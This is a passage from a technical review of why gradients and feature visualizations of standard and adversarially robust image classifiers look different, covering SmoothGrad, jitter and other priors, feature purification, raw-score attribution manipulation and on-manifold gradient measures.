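None of this changes the classifier. Its accuracy falls from 87% to 43% when a faint alternating pattern is added to each row, changing every pixel by 0.033 in the direction that counts against the correct class. A classifier that used only $s$ would stay at 84%, so someone who had seen only the clean wave would have no reason to expect this drop.

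### What robust training does to the same pattern

Ilyas and colleagues analyse adversarial training in a model of this kind. Examples from the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, then classifies with the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the robust version, an adversary first moves each example by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$ to make it as unlikely as possible under the learner's estimates.

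The adversary measures distance in pixels, while the classifier in effect measures it in standard deviations. A move of 0.2 is more than one standard deviation along $h$ but only a fifth of one along $s$. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this mismatch determines how vulnerable the ordinary classifier is. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when every direction has the same variance.

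Their second theorem gives the estimates that robust training produces. The mean stays the same, and the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the adversary's budget. The term $\tfrac1\lambda I$ adds the same variance in every direction. That matters little for a pattern that already varies a lot, and a great deal for a faint, reliable one.

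For example, when $1/\lambda=1$, the learned variance of $s$ rises from 1 to 2.62, while that of $h$ rises 36-fold, from $1/30$ to 1.2. Dividing the means by these variances gives weights of 0.382 and 0.083, a ratio of about 1:0.22. The robust classifier's plain gradient is then mostly the smooth wave, and its decisions depend mostly on that wave.

The table shows the weight of $h$ for each method when the weight of $s$ is 1. The last column shows the accuracy after the alternating change of 0.033 per pixel.

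| Method | $h$ in the picture | $h$ in the classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 | 87% | 43% |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 87% | 43% |
| Shifts of 0 and 1 pixel | 0 | 3 | 87% | 43% |
| Total variation, $\beta=2$ | 0.0006 | 3 | 87% | 43% |
| Fourier scale $1/f$ | 0.0002 | 3 | 87% | 43% |
| Training with noise, $\sigma=0.15$ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 87% | 60% |
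| Robust training, $1/\lambda=0.05$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 86% | 72% |
| Robust training, $1/\lambda=1$ | 0.22 | 0.22 | 85% | 82% |

Jitter hides a pattern that the classifier still uses, while robust training makes the classifier use it less. Noise added when making the picture leaves the ratio at 1:3, but the same kind of noise added during training increases the variance of $h$ and lowers its weight. This effect, shown in the row for training with noise, helps explain why Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps from networks trained that way.

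Jitter and robust training both suppress $h$ here because I made $h$ both fine and faint. If the alternating pattern had the large difference between classes and the smooth pattern had the small one, robust training would keep the alternating pattern, and the robust classifier's gradient would look like static. Jitter would still remove the alternating pattern and leave only the smooth one, which gives 71% accuracy by itself. The two methods produce similar pictures only to the extent that the fine patterns in photographs are also the faint ones.

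Ilyas and colleagues prove the formula for uncorrelated patterns, and only for budgets below a threshold they do not calculate. They also replace the limit on each example's change with a limit on the average squared length of the changes, and the two versions agree exactly only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. Counting only $s$ and $h$, $1/\lambda=1$ corresponds to a budget of about 1.1, which is enough to reverse the average of $s$ as well as that of $h$ and may be outside the range the proof covers. The smaller value in the table, 0.05, corresponds to a budget of about 0.16, which can reverse the average of $h$ but not that of $s$.

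### Why the robust gradient points between the classes

The third theorem of Ilyas and colleagues turns this into a statement about gradients. It compares the direction of the classifier's gradient with the direction from one class average to the other. If $\kappa$ is the largest variance divided by the smallest, the worst possible choice of class averages gives an angle whose cosine is

$$\frac{2\sqrt\kappa}{1+\kappa}.$$

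Robust training brings the variances closer together, so $\kappa$ falls and the worst angle shrinks. In the example, $\kappa$ drops from 30 to 2.2, and the worst angle drops from 69 degrees to 22. With the actual class averages, the standard gradient is 66 degrees from the line between the classes, while the robust gradient is only 7 degrees from it.

The theorem compares worst cases, so by itself it doesn't guarantee an improvement for any particular pair of classes. It also doesn't cover human vision. The robust gradient looks meaningful if the difference between the class averages looks meaningful, as it does for the smooth wave but may not for two categories of photograph.

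A bigger gap is that a linear classifier has the same gradient for every image. Tsipras and colleagues saw robust gradients follow the edges of the object in each photograph. No linear model can reproduce that, because it requires units that activate for some images and not others.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study such a network, with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. Their artificial images are sums of a few patterns from a fixed list,

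$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi,$$

where the columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ are $d$ perpendicular patterns, $z$ contains the amount of each, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ amounts are nonzero in any image. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the amounts, with weights $w^\star_j$ of similar size.

They prove that ordinary training classifies these images almost perfectly, and that many hidden units end up with weights of roughly the form

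$$w_i \approx \Theta(1)\,\mathbf{M}_j + \sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)w^\star_{j'}\mathbf{M}_{j'}.$$

Here $\Theta$ means "of this size, up to a constant factor". Each unit has learned one clean pattern plus a trace of every other pattern in the list. Allen-Zhu and Li call these traces a dense mixture.

Gradient descent causes the mixture. Each step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the patterns always correlates slightly with the label. So a little of that sum accumulates in every unit, even one that already detects its own pattern well. The proof holds even with unlimited training data and very long training, so a shortage of examples is not the cause.

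With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=28$, and ignoring constant factors, the mixture has a length of 0.28, compared with 1 for the clean pattern. An ordinary image contains only about 28 of the patterns, in positive and negative amounts, so the mixture's response to it is only about 0.003. A perturbation of the same length that points along the mixture contains a little of every pattern and produces a response of 0.28, about 100 times as large. This is why the network works well on ordinary images but fails on adversarial ones.

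The input gradient is the sum of the active units' weights. Their clean patterns are perpendicular, so 28 of them add up to a length of $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3. The mixtures all point the same way, so they add up to $28\times0.28$, about 7.8. The mixture can therefore make up most of the gradient even though each unit's weights are mostly the clean pattern.

SmoothGrad would not remove this kind of static, because averaging over noisy copies of the input changes how often each unit is active but not the direction of the mixture it contributes when active.

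Adversarial training does remove the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a short period of adversarial training after ordinary training makes the network robust to any perturbation up to a certain length, and that the total change in the weights is small compared with their size. On this account, the standard network already contains the clean patterns, and the robust network uses much the same features with the mixtures taken out.

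They also looked for this in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first layer of AlexNet can be viewed directly, because each unit's weights form an 11-by-11 colour picture. These pictures contain visible noise after ordinary training, while adversarial training produces cleaner versions of similar patterns.

For deeper layers of ResNet-34, gradient ascent ran for 2,000 steps from a random image, with no jitter or learned image model, only a mild pull towards grey (or black, for one set of pictures). The standard network produced images with little that was recognizable, while the robust one produced clear shapes, such as a car without the surrounding clutter. Stronger attacks during training increased the effect.

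These deep-layer pictures would be weak evidence if the two networks had learned unrelated units. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore fixed the earlier layers at robust weights, trained the rest normally, and then continued with adversarial training. Most units kept similar weights through adversarial training, while different units within a network had dissimilar weights. After normal training, the ResNet classified over 80% of images correctly but none under attack. After adversarial training, it classified over 65% correctly, and over 42% under attack.

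The proof covers much less than these experiments. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, perpendicular patterns and unit thresholds raised on a fixed schedule, and it assumes that adversarial training starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. In practice people usually start from random weights. The starting point made almost no difference to ResNet-34's accuracy under the strongest Euclidean attack Allen-Zhu and Li tried (42.3% from random weights and 42.2% from trained ones), but that doesn't show that the features were the same. They also note that photographs have much richer structure than their artificial images, so the unwanted part of a unit may be more than a dense mixture.

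Feature purification gives the best theoretical reason to think jitter could replace adversarial training. If the clean pattern is already in the standard network, and the mixture hardly responds to ordinary images, a picture of the pattern alone leaves out very little. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that the clear pictures from robust networks are unsurprising, since jitter was already known to work on standard ones.

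In the two-pattern row, by contrast, jitter removes something that improves accuracy on ordinary inputs. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that photographs do contain patterns like $h$. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a particular wrong class, then labeled it with that class. Every label was wrong to a human viewer, but a new network trained normally on these images still classified 43.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they used a robust network to guide the alterations instead, the figure was 5.8%.

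The alterations that fool a standard network include patterns that predict the label. The experiment shows that a network can use these patterns, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary prediction depends on them. The static in a real network could be partly useless mixture and partly useful pattern, and a jittered picture looks equally clean either way.

### Scores that can change without changing the predictions

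Everything so far assumes that the gradient of a class score describes how the network classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that it doesn't have to. Add the same function $g(x)$ to the raw score of every class:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x)+g(x).$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every raw score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same on every image. But the gradient of each raw score becomes $\nabla S_c(x)+\nabla g(x)$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

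In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They added up the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every class score. Then they applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a heat map of the important regions, to the scores. The map for a soccer ball moved to the empty top left corner, and so did the maps for a maze and a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change, and neither did the network's answers.

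SmoothGrad does not protect against this. When applied to the raw score, it adds the gradient of the smoothed $g$ to the map, so $g$ would average out only if it fluctuated rapidly. Feature visualization has the same problem when it maximizes the raw class score, as Olah and colleagues recommend. Kaur and colleagues also maximize raw scores, because these gave them better-looking pictures.

Adding $g$ can make even a robust network's raw-score gradient look like static. The network's answers stay the same under every attack, so it is exactly as robust as before. Adding $g$ can also make a standard network's raw-score gradient look like a gazelle. A clear picture of a raw score is therefore neither a necessary result of robustness nor proof of it.

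Using the difference between two raw scores, $S_a-S_b$, the probabilities, or the loss avoids the problem, because none of these contains $g$. Tsipras and colleagues used loss gradients, so their comparison of standard and robust networks is unaffected, but the problem does arise when comparing their pictures with SmoothGrad maps of a raw score, which describe a different output.

This shows only that someone could add such a function to a network. Lerma and Lucas suggest that one could also arise by accident, since the training loss is the same with or without $g$ and so doesn't favor removing it. This leaves open how much of an ordinary network's raw-score gradient comes from such a function.

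Using the loss or the probabilities also doesn't protect against every kind of manipulation. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes networks trained with an extra term that pushed the input gradient towards an arbitrary block of pixels in the top left corner. These networks were as accurate as normally trained ones, but their SmoothGrad maps became uninterpretable too.

Since the raw-score gradient could be anything, Srinivas and Fleuret ask why it has any recognizable structure in ordinary networks. They start from the fact that a softmax classifier can also be read as a model of what images look like. If the classes are equally common, one can define

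$$p(x\mid c)\propto e^{S_c(x)},$$

so that the images with the highest scores for gazelle are the most probable gazelle images. The gradient of the raw score then points towards images that are more probable under this hidden model. Their hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when the hidden model happens to resemble real photographs.

To test it, they added a training term that brings the two closer together. They report that gradients became clearer and more informative when the match improved, and less so when it got worse. The clearer gradients came with lower accuracy. An 18-layer ResNet fell from 78.0% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

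On this reading, feature visualization searches for the most probable image of a class. Jitter and image priors bias the search towards natural-looking images. The resulting image may reveal a good deal about the hidden model but little about how the network distinguishes classes, because adding $g$ changes only the hidden model. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training also improves the hidden model, since both kinds of training tend to limit the size of the gradient.

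## Side-by-side pictures from standard and robust networks

In the two-pattern model, jitter makes a standard classifier's picture look as clean as a robust classifier's. Researchers have mostly tested whether priors do the same for real networks by viewing pictures side by side. In comparisons from 2018 and 2019, robust networks produced much better pictures than standard ones. Stronger priors have since produced far better pictures from standard networks, but those studies didn't include a robust network for comparison.

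### Plain gradients

For each of three datasets, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks of the same design normally and adversarially, then displayed their loss gradients on the same images. The datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges many of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. The Restricted ImageNet networks were all ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer design. For colour images, they clipped each gradient to within three standard deviations of its mean and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They applied the same rule to standard and robust networks, so it is unlikely to explain why the standard networks' gradients look like static and the robust networks' gradients follow edges.

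The rule for displaying gradients matters when comparing pictures from different papers. Tsipras and colleagues kept the signs of the gradient, while Smilkov and colleagues displayed absolute values. A robust gradient from the first paper and a SmoothGrad map from the second would look different even if the underlying numbers were the same.

Tsipras and colleagues also started from a test image and used PGD, which follows the loss gradient uphill, to search for the image with the highest loss within a Euclidean distance of 40. The Euclidean budget during training was only 1. A distance of 40, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about a tenth of its full range, which leaves room for a visible object. With robust networks, the results often looked like real examples of another class, while those from standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

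Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient pictures exploratory and include no smoothed or jittered pictures of the standard networks. Their pictures therefore establish that the two kinds of network differ without a prior, but not whether they would still differ if a prior were applied to the standard networks.

### Smoothed gradients

Several studies have applied other gradient methods to both kinds of network. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) compares a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using the score gradient, the loss gradient and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation gave clearer maps than either plain gradient. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses SmoothGrad and then removes small values from the maps. The robust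 network's maps were easier to interpret, especially on CIFAR-10, but the standard network's maps sometimes highlighted a bird's head and neck or the rear of an airplane.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used a larger and better matched set of pictures. They tested standard (normally trained) and robust (adversarially trained) versions of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They made SmoothGrad maps of the standard networks, using 50 to 800 noisy copies of each photograph, and compared each map with the plain gradient of the robust version.

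Averaging more copies made the standard network's map more similar to the robust network's gradient. For ResNet-50, the similarity rose by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. Guided backpropagation also raised the similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377 on a scale where identical images score 1. With either method, the maps remained far from identical.

Bansal and colleagues treat this as a warning, because smoothing makes two very different classifiers look more alike than they are. The two ResNet-50s have 75.6% and 56.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A more favourable interpretation follows from feature purification. The standard network may already contain the robust network's patterns, and averaging may uncover them. The similarity scores fit both interpretations, but they could also rise just because the robust gradient is smooth and averaging makes the standard network's map smooth too.

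Bansal and colleagues also applied SmoothGrad to the robust networks, and the resulting maps looked sharper and less noisy than the smoothed maps from the standard networks. Smoothing therefore reduced the difference between the networks' gradient maps but did not remove it.

### Feature visualization with and without priors

Engstrom and colleagues made the closest comparison between robust training and visualization priors. They visualized units in the last layer before the class scores. Each search started from a photograph or random noise and took 200 steps. They limited the search to a distance of 1,000 from its starting point, but two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart, so the limit had no effect.

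Feature visualization without a prior produced recognizable features for the robust ResNet-50 but mostly not for the standard one. The test photographs that most strongly activated the robust network's units contained the same features, which is evidence that they were not artifacts of the search.

They then looked at how priors affected pictures from standard networks, using two sets. The first came from Olah and colleagues, who had visualized the corresponding layer of GoogLeNet with regularization, Fourier variables and decorrelated colours. The second set, made with jitter and random rotation, showed the first four units of that layer in VGG16, another ImageNet design. Engstrom and colleagues chose VGG16 because its pictures looked best among the modern designs. They found that the regularized pictures looked better than the unregularized ones, but still much worse than the robust network's.

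This result is weakened by the fact that the architecture changes along with the training. The robust network is a ResNet-50, the regularized standard networks are a VGG16 and a GoogLeNet, and there is no regularized picture of the standard ResNet-50. Choosing VGG16 probably made the priors look better, since it was the architecture with the best pictures. On the other hand, jitter and rotation are fairly mild priors. Four units are also a small sample.

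The gap might also come from the units themselves. Olah and colleagues remarked that the neurons in this GoogLeNet layer do not seem to represent particularly meaningful ideas. If a unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things, an accurate picture of it should be confusing, and a prior could make the picture clear only by leaving out part of the mixture. Robust training would then have an advantage that no visualization method could match, because it changes what the units respond to.

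Engstrom and colleagues' more general objection to priors is that once the search includes an assumption about what images should look like, its effect is difficult to separate from the network's. In another experiment that illustrates this, they altered a source photograph to make its activations in the last layer before the scores match those of a different, target photograph. With the standard network, they could get close to a match while barely changing the source, and the result usually still looked like the source. With the robust network, they could not get close until the image had changed by much more than the training budget allowed, and by then it resembled the target.

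In a standard network, many images that look completely different can produce nearly the same activations, and a prior selects the natural-looking ones. In a robust network, far fewer unnatural-looking images produce those activations, so a natural-looking result is better evidence about the network.

### Following a smoothed gradient

Kaur and colleagues obtained clear pictures from a network trained without adversarial training. They took a ResNet-50 that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had earlier trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, and averaged its output over noise with $\sigma=0.5$, much more than SmoothGrad normally uses. Starting from a photograph, they chose a different class and followed the smoothed gradient of that class's score for 300 steps, averaging 20 noisy copies at each step and staying within a Euclidean distance of 40 of the original.

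The resulting images took on features of the chosen class, and so did those from an adversarially trained network, while a normally trained network produced only a grainy version of the original. Kaur and colleagues picked the photographs and classes for most of their examples at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from choosing favourable cases. When they synthesized whole images instead of altering photographs, the results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

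With training noise of $\sigma=1$, the search tended to produce a single object, while with $\sigma=0.25$ it scattered features of the class around the image. Adding adversarial training to the noisy training made little difference to the pictures, even though it gives much better guaranteed robustness.

The number of noisy copies also had little effect. Kaur and colleagues tried between 1 and 75 copies per step and saw no large difference above 20. With a single copy, the pictures were slightly less developed, and a terrier had fewer ears than in the other versions.

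The experiment doesn't really test whether training on noise helps more than averaging. Even with one copy per step, the search draws new noise at each of its 300 small steps, and the steps add up. It therefore combines 300 noisy gradients, compared with 6,000 for 20 copies and 22,500 for 75. All of these searches climb the same smoothed score, and the number of copies only determines how accurately each step estimates its gradient.

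Separating the effect of noise training from that of gradient smoothing would require following the plain gradient of the noise-trained network and the smoothed gradient of the normally trained one. Kaur and colleagues show neither. They also used a step size of 2.8 for the normally trained network and 0.7 for the other two, so the comparison changes the search as well as the network.

Other work suggests that training and averaging both contribute. Smilkov and colleagues got their clearest gradient maps by combining the two. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a reason training might matter. It derives a hidden objective in the loss for noisy training images, called gradient alignment, which acts on the network's gradients as well as its answers. It also connects this objective with the pictures of Kaur and colleagues. In the two-pattern model,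 training also has a role that averaging lacks, because only noise during training changes the weights.

### Clear pictures from standard CLIP models

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced much better images from standard networks. They used CLIP models, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers and learn to give matching pairs similar lists. They searched for an image whose list points in the same direction as the list for a caption, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels quickly finds an image that matches very well but looks like noise.

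Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds the image from components at many resolutions:

$$I = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

Each $P_r$ is a picture of $r$ by $r$ pixels, with $r$ ranging from 1 to 224. The method resizes them all to 224 by 224 and adds them up. The $\tanh$ keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts every $P_r$ at once.

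Like the Fourier parameterization, this makes coarse patterns grow faster. If enlarging the 56 by 56 component repeats each value over a block of 4 by 4 pixels, the gradient for each value is the sum of 16 pixel gradients, and any change to the value goes to all 16 pixels. When those gradients are equal, this component changes the block 16 times as fast as the full-resolution component. When they alternate between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, they cancel out, and this component does not change. The full-resolution component can still produce static, so the method excludes no image. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why it avoids static so well.

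Each image takes 100 steps. Each step averages the gradients of three CLIP models over 32 copies of the image, which are randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and have added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. That makes 9,600 gradients per image, which take seconds to compute on one graphics processor. The resulting images include erupting volcanoes with plumes of smoke, Cambridge on a winter night, and recognizable national flags.

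Fort and Whitaker also tested their method with parts left out. Optimizing the pixels directly gave adversarial patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three-model average gave the image some structure, but it still lacked coherence. It became a natural-looking picture only when they added the multi-resolution components. The middle version is close to the experiment missing from Kaur and colleagues' paper, because it follows a smoothed gradient on normally trained networks. Smoothing did not produce a coherent picture there, even combined with shifts and an average over several models. But this is a single example, and it used a different kind of network and less noise.

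The content of these pictures is hard to attribute to the prior. A learned generator could have supplied a volcano from its training photographs, but a preference for coarse patterns contains no information about volcanoes, so the shape of the plume and its place in the landscape must come from the CLIP models. Fort and Whitaker also reconstructed photographs from the 512 numbers that CLIP assigns to each one, and recovered the main objects, layout and colours. Engstrom and colleagues had failed at a similar task with a standard ResNet-50 and no prior. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a standard network can retain much visual information that plain gradient ascent doesn't recover.

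However, a network can contain the information for a natural-looking volcano without relying on it. Fort and Whitaker note that the natural images and the static both match the caption, and that both kinds of pattern predict it. Small, targeted changes to the pixels can still fool CLIP models, so the networks that produce the clear pictures remain sensitive to patterns the pictures leave out.

Fort and Whitaker deliberately suppress one response of this kind. Images optimized to match a caption under CLIP tend to spell out the caption, because written words also raise the score. To prevent this, they add the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" with a negative weight, which steers the search away from anything resembling text. This improves the picture for someone who wants a volcano, but it hides an important part of what CLIP responds to.

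The same conflict appears in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which uses Direct Ascent Synthesis because unconstrained searches tend to produce images that depend on quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others. Removing the quirks makes sense when the aim is an image that works across models, but they are part of what the model computes, so they matter when the aim is to understand that particular model.

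Some problems remain even if legibility is the only goal. Fort and Whitaker found that quality varied between runs and captions, and that some CLIP models gave particularly bad images for no obvious reason. They suggested that robust models might be better at generating images, but did not test any.

### When a stronger prior changes the subject

A prior can also change what a picture appears to show. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. They varied each prior separately and compared the results, though the model is not a classifier and they had no robust version of it.

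They searched for images that activate either a raw channel or a sparse autoencoder feature in the same layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For both kinds of target, they tried three strengths of random transformation as well as none. The mildest of the three was a shift of 1, a rotation of 5 degrees and a scale of 1.1, and the strongest was a shift of 16, a rotation of 45 degrees and a scale of 1.8.

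Mild transformations gave the best pictures for most of the six raw channels tested. Without transformations, the pictures contained dense repeating artifacts, and stronger ones washed out the structure. In one channel, the mild setting produced clear hills and trees, while the strongest left only abstract colour. Of the six autoencoder features, some looked better under strong transformations and others under mild ones or none.

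Feature 14 changed the most. With weak constraints, its picture was a muddy texture that looked a little like a crowd. Strong transformations turned it into a clear cable-like structure. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the search had been stuck at an uninterpretable local maximum and that the transformations helped it escape.

There is fairly good evidence that the cables are not just a product of the transformations. The same structure appeared when they penalized extreme values in the compressed image, and when they kept its mean and variance close to normal values. Neither penalty involves rotation or scale. Cable-like structures also appear in the training images that activate the feature. The crowd-like texture could still be accurate, since one feature can respond to several things. If they had looked only at the version with strong transformations, they would have had no sign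 that another picture existed.

The starting image also mattered a lot. In a test that Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran before tuning the other constraints, every search that started from random noise ended in high-frequency noise. They got coherent pictures when they started instead from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the target feature turned up. The test doesn't show whether starting from random noise would have worked with the tuned constraints. Engstrom and colleagues' robust network gave recognizable features even from random noise.

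Changing the target improved the pictures more than changing the prior. Raw channels mostly gave incoherent mixtures, such as eyes, paws, feathers and fur in one image, while many autoencoder features gave consistent pictures of a single thing, such as a human figure or roses. If the same holds for classifiers, part of the gap that Engstrom and colleagues saw might come from visualizing individual units of a standard network, and better-chosen combinations of units could give clearer pictures without robust training. This is an extrapolation from one layer of an image generator, and nobody in these studies tested it on a standard and a robust classifier side by side.

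### Comparisons still missing

A fair comparison needs four pictures for each target, made with and without the prior from a standard network and a robust network of the same design. The table shows which of these the main studies provide.

| Study | Standard, plain | Standard, with prior or smoothing | Robust, plain | Robust, with prior or smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
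| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50, VGG16 | VGG16, GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | No |
| Kaur and colleagues | Yes | No | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet |
| Fort and Whitaker | CLIP | CLIP | No | No |

Only Bansal and colleagues have all four pictures, and theirs are gradient maps. For feature visualization, the strongest priors and the robust networks appear in separate studies. A picture of a robust network made with a strong prior would be especially useful. If the prior barely changed the picture, that would suggest robust training had already removed most of what the prior suppresses. If the prior greatly improved it, the robust network's picture without the prior would not be a good standard for judging the others.

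Even with all four pictures, the settings for each would need to be tuned equally carefully. Szokalski and Modrzejewski adjusted one group of settings at a time and kept a change when the pictures looked better. They tried both options for the noise used in the search and reported the better one for each feature. They also limited most of their tests to the channels and features with the most promising starting images. These are sensible ways to develop a method, but they favour it over an alternative that nobody has tuned as carefully. The number of steps also matters, because their pictures were clear after 100 steps, but at the higher learning rates, static returned when the search continued for 1,000 or 2,000.

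Choosing settings by eye also favours legible pictures, whether or not they are faithful. Anyone comparing the two versions of feature 14 would keep the picture of cables and discard the one of a crowd, even if the feature responded mainly to the muddy texture.

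## Numerical measurements of clarity and of faithfulness

Several groups have scored pictures numerically. Some scores measure clarity by comparing a picture with photographs, with a generative model of photographs, or with the name of the class. Others measure faithfulness by checking whether the pixels that a gradient map marks as important carry the information needed to classify the image. Robust training raises both kinds of score, at least up to a point. Smoothing and image priors also raise clarity, but there is much less evidence that they raise faithfulness. The main exception is a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

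### Gradients that stay close to natural images

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but describing the changes that turn it into another plausible photograph probably takes far fewer numbers. If so, photographs lie near a manifold, which is a thin, possibly curved surface inside a larger space. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses this idea to explain why some gradients look meaningful.

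At an image $x$ on the manifold, any small change splits into a part that runs along the surface and a part that leaves it. Let the matrix $P_x$ keep the first part and $P_x^\perp$ the second. Draw Gaussian noise $u$ and take its off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$. A network output $f$ is off-manifold robust, with constant $\rho$, if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho.$$

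A small $\rho$ means that the output hardly responds to changes that lead away from natural images. A matching definition for the gradient asks how much of its squared length points off the manifold:

$$\frac{\|P_x^\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho.$$

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two fractions are equal as the noise shrinks to zero. A small change $u$ in the input changes the output by $\nabla f(x)^\top u$. The average square of this output change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ for the full noise and $\sigma^2\|P_x^\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2$ for the off-manifold part, so $\sigma^2$ cancels in their ratio. For example, if the gradient's component along the manifold has length 3 and its component off the manifold has length 4, both fractions are 16/25, or 0.64.

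The theorem doesn't mention human vision. To connect it with legibility, they consider an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution of images in every class. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla\log p(c\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Every term on the right lies along the manifold, so the gradient does too. If the background has the same distribution in every class, it contributes equally to every term and cancels out. The ideal gradient therefore covers only the parts of the image that help identify the class. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that a gradient looks meaningful exactly when it has this property.

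They tested the idea on ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of three kinds of robust training: a penalty on long gradients, noise added to the training images, and adversarial training. They used an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image. They couldn't calculate the ideal gradient, so they used a diffusion model to estimate $\nabla\log p(x\mid c)$ or $\nabla\log p(x)$, the direction in which the image becomes more probable. They compared this estimate with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on AlexNet's activations that agrees well with human judgements.

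The networks with little or no robust training responded more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold changes of the same size. As robust training increased, the off-manifold response shrank, the on-manifold response stayed about the same, and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain point, the on-manifold response shrank too, accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less similar again. Srinivas and colleagues call these three regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. Gradient similarity rose and fell in the same way on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They describe off-manifold robustness and gradient similarity as well correlated, but show this with curves rather than a correlation coefficient.

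So more adversarial training does not always give a clearer gradient. The manifold explanation is less certain, partly because a network can respond less to each off-manifold change and still have most of its gradient pointing off the manifold. If a network responded equally to small changes of equal length in 128 on-manifold directions and 2,944 off-manifold ones, 96% of its squared gradient would lie off the manifold. Reducing that share to 50% would require each off-manifold response to be about five times smaller than each on-manifold one.

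The clarity score may also measure something that doesn't affect the classifier's answers. For the main CIFAR-10 curves, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten raw class scores. Write each raw score as the average over the classes plus a difference from that average:

$$S_c(x)=m(x)+d_c(x), \qquad \sum_c d_c(x)=0.$$

The sum of the ten gradients is $10\,\nabla m(x)$. Softmax cancels $m$, just as it cancels the function $g$ that Srinivas and Fleuret added to every score, so these curves depend only on a quantity that has no effect on any prediction. The comparison showed no qualitative difference when repeated with the predicted class alone, but that raw score also contains $m$. So the results are better evidence for Srinivas and Fleuret's conjecture that robust training improves the classifier's hidden model of images than for the claim that the gradient shows how the network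 distinguishes classes. The diffusion model also describes whole images, including backgrounds that an ideal classifier would ignore.

In a smaller experiment without the diffusion model, Srinivas and colleagues placed an uninformative letter A above or below each handwritten digit, then added noise to only the digit or only the letter. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

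### Whether SmoothGrad has the same effect

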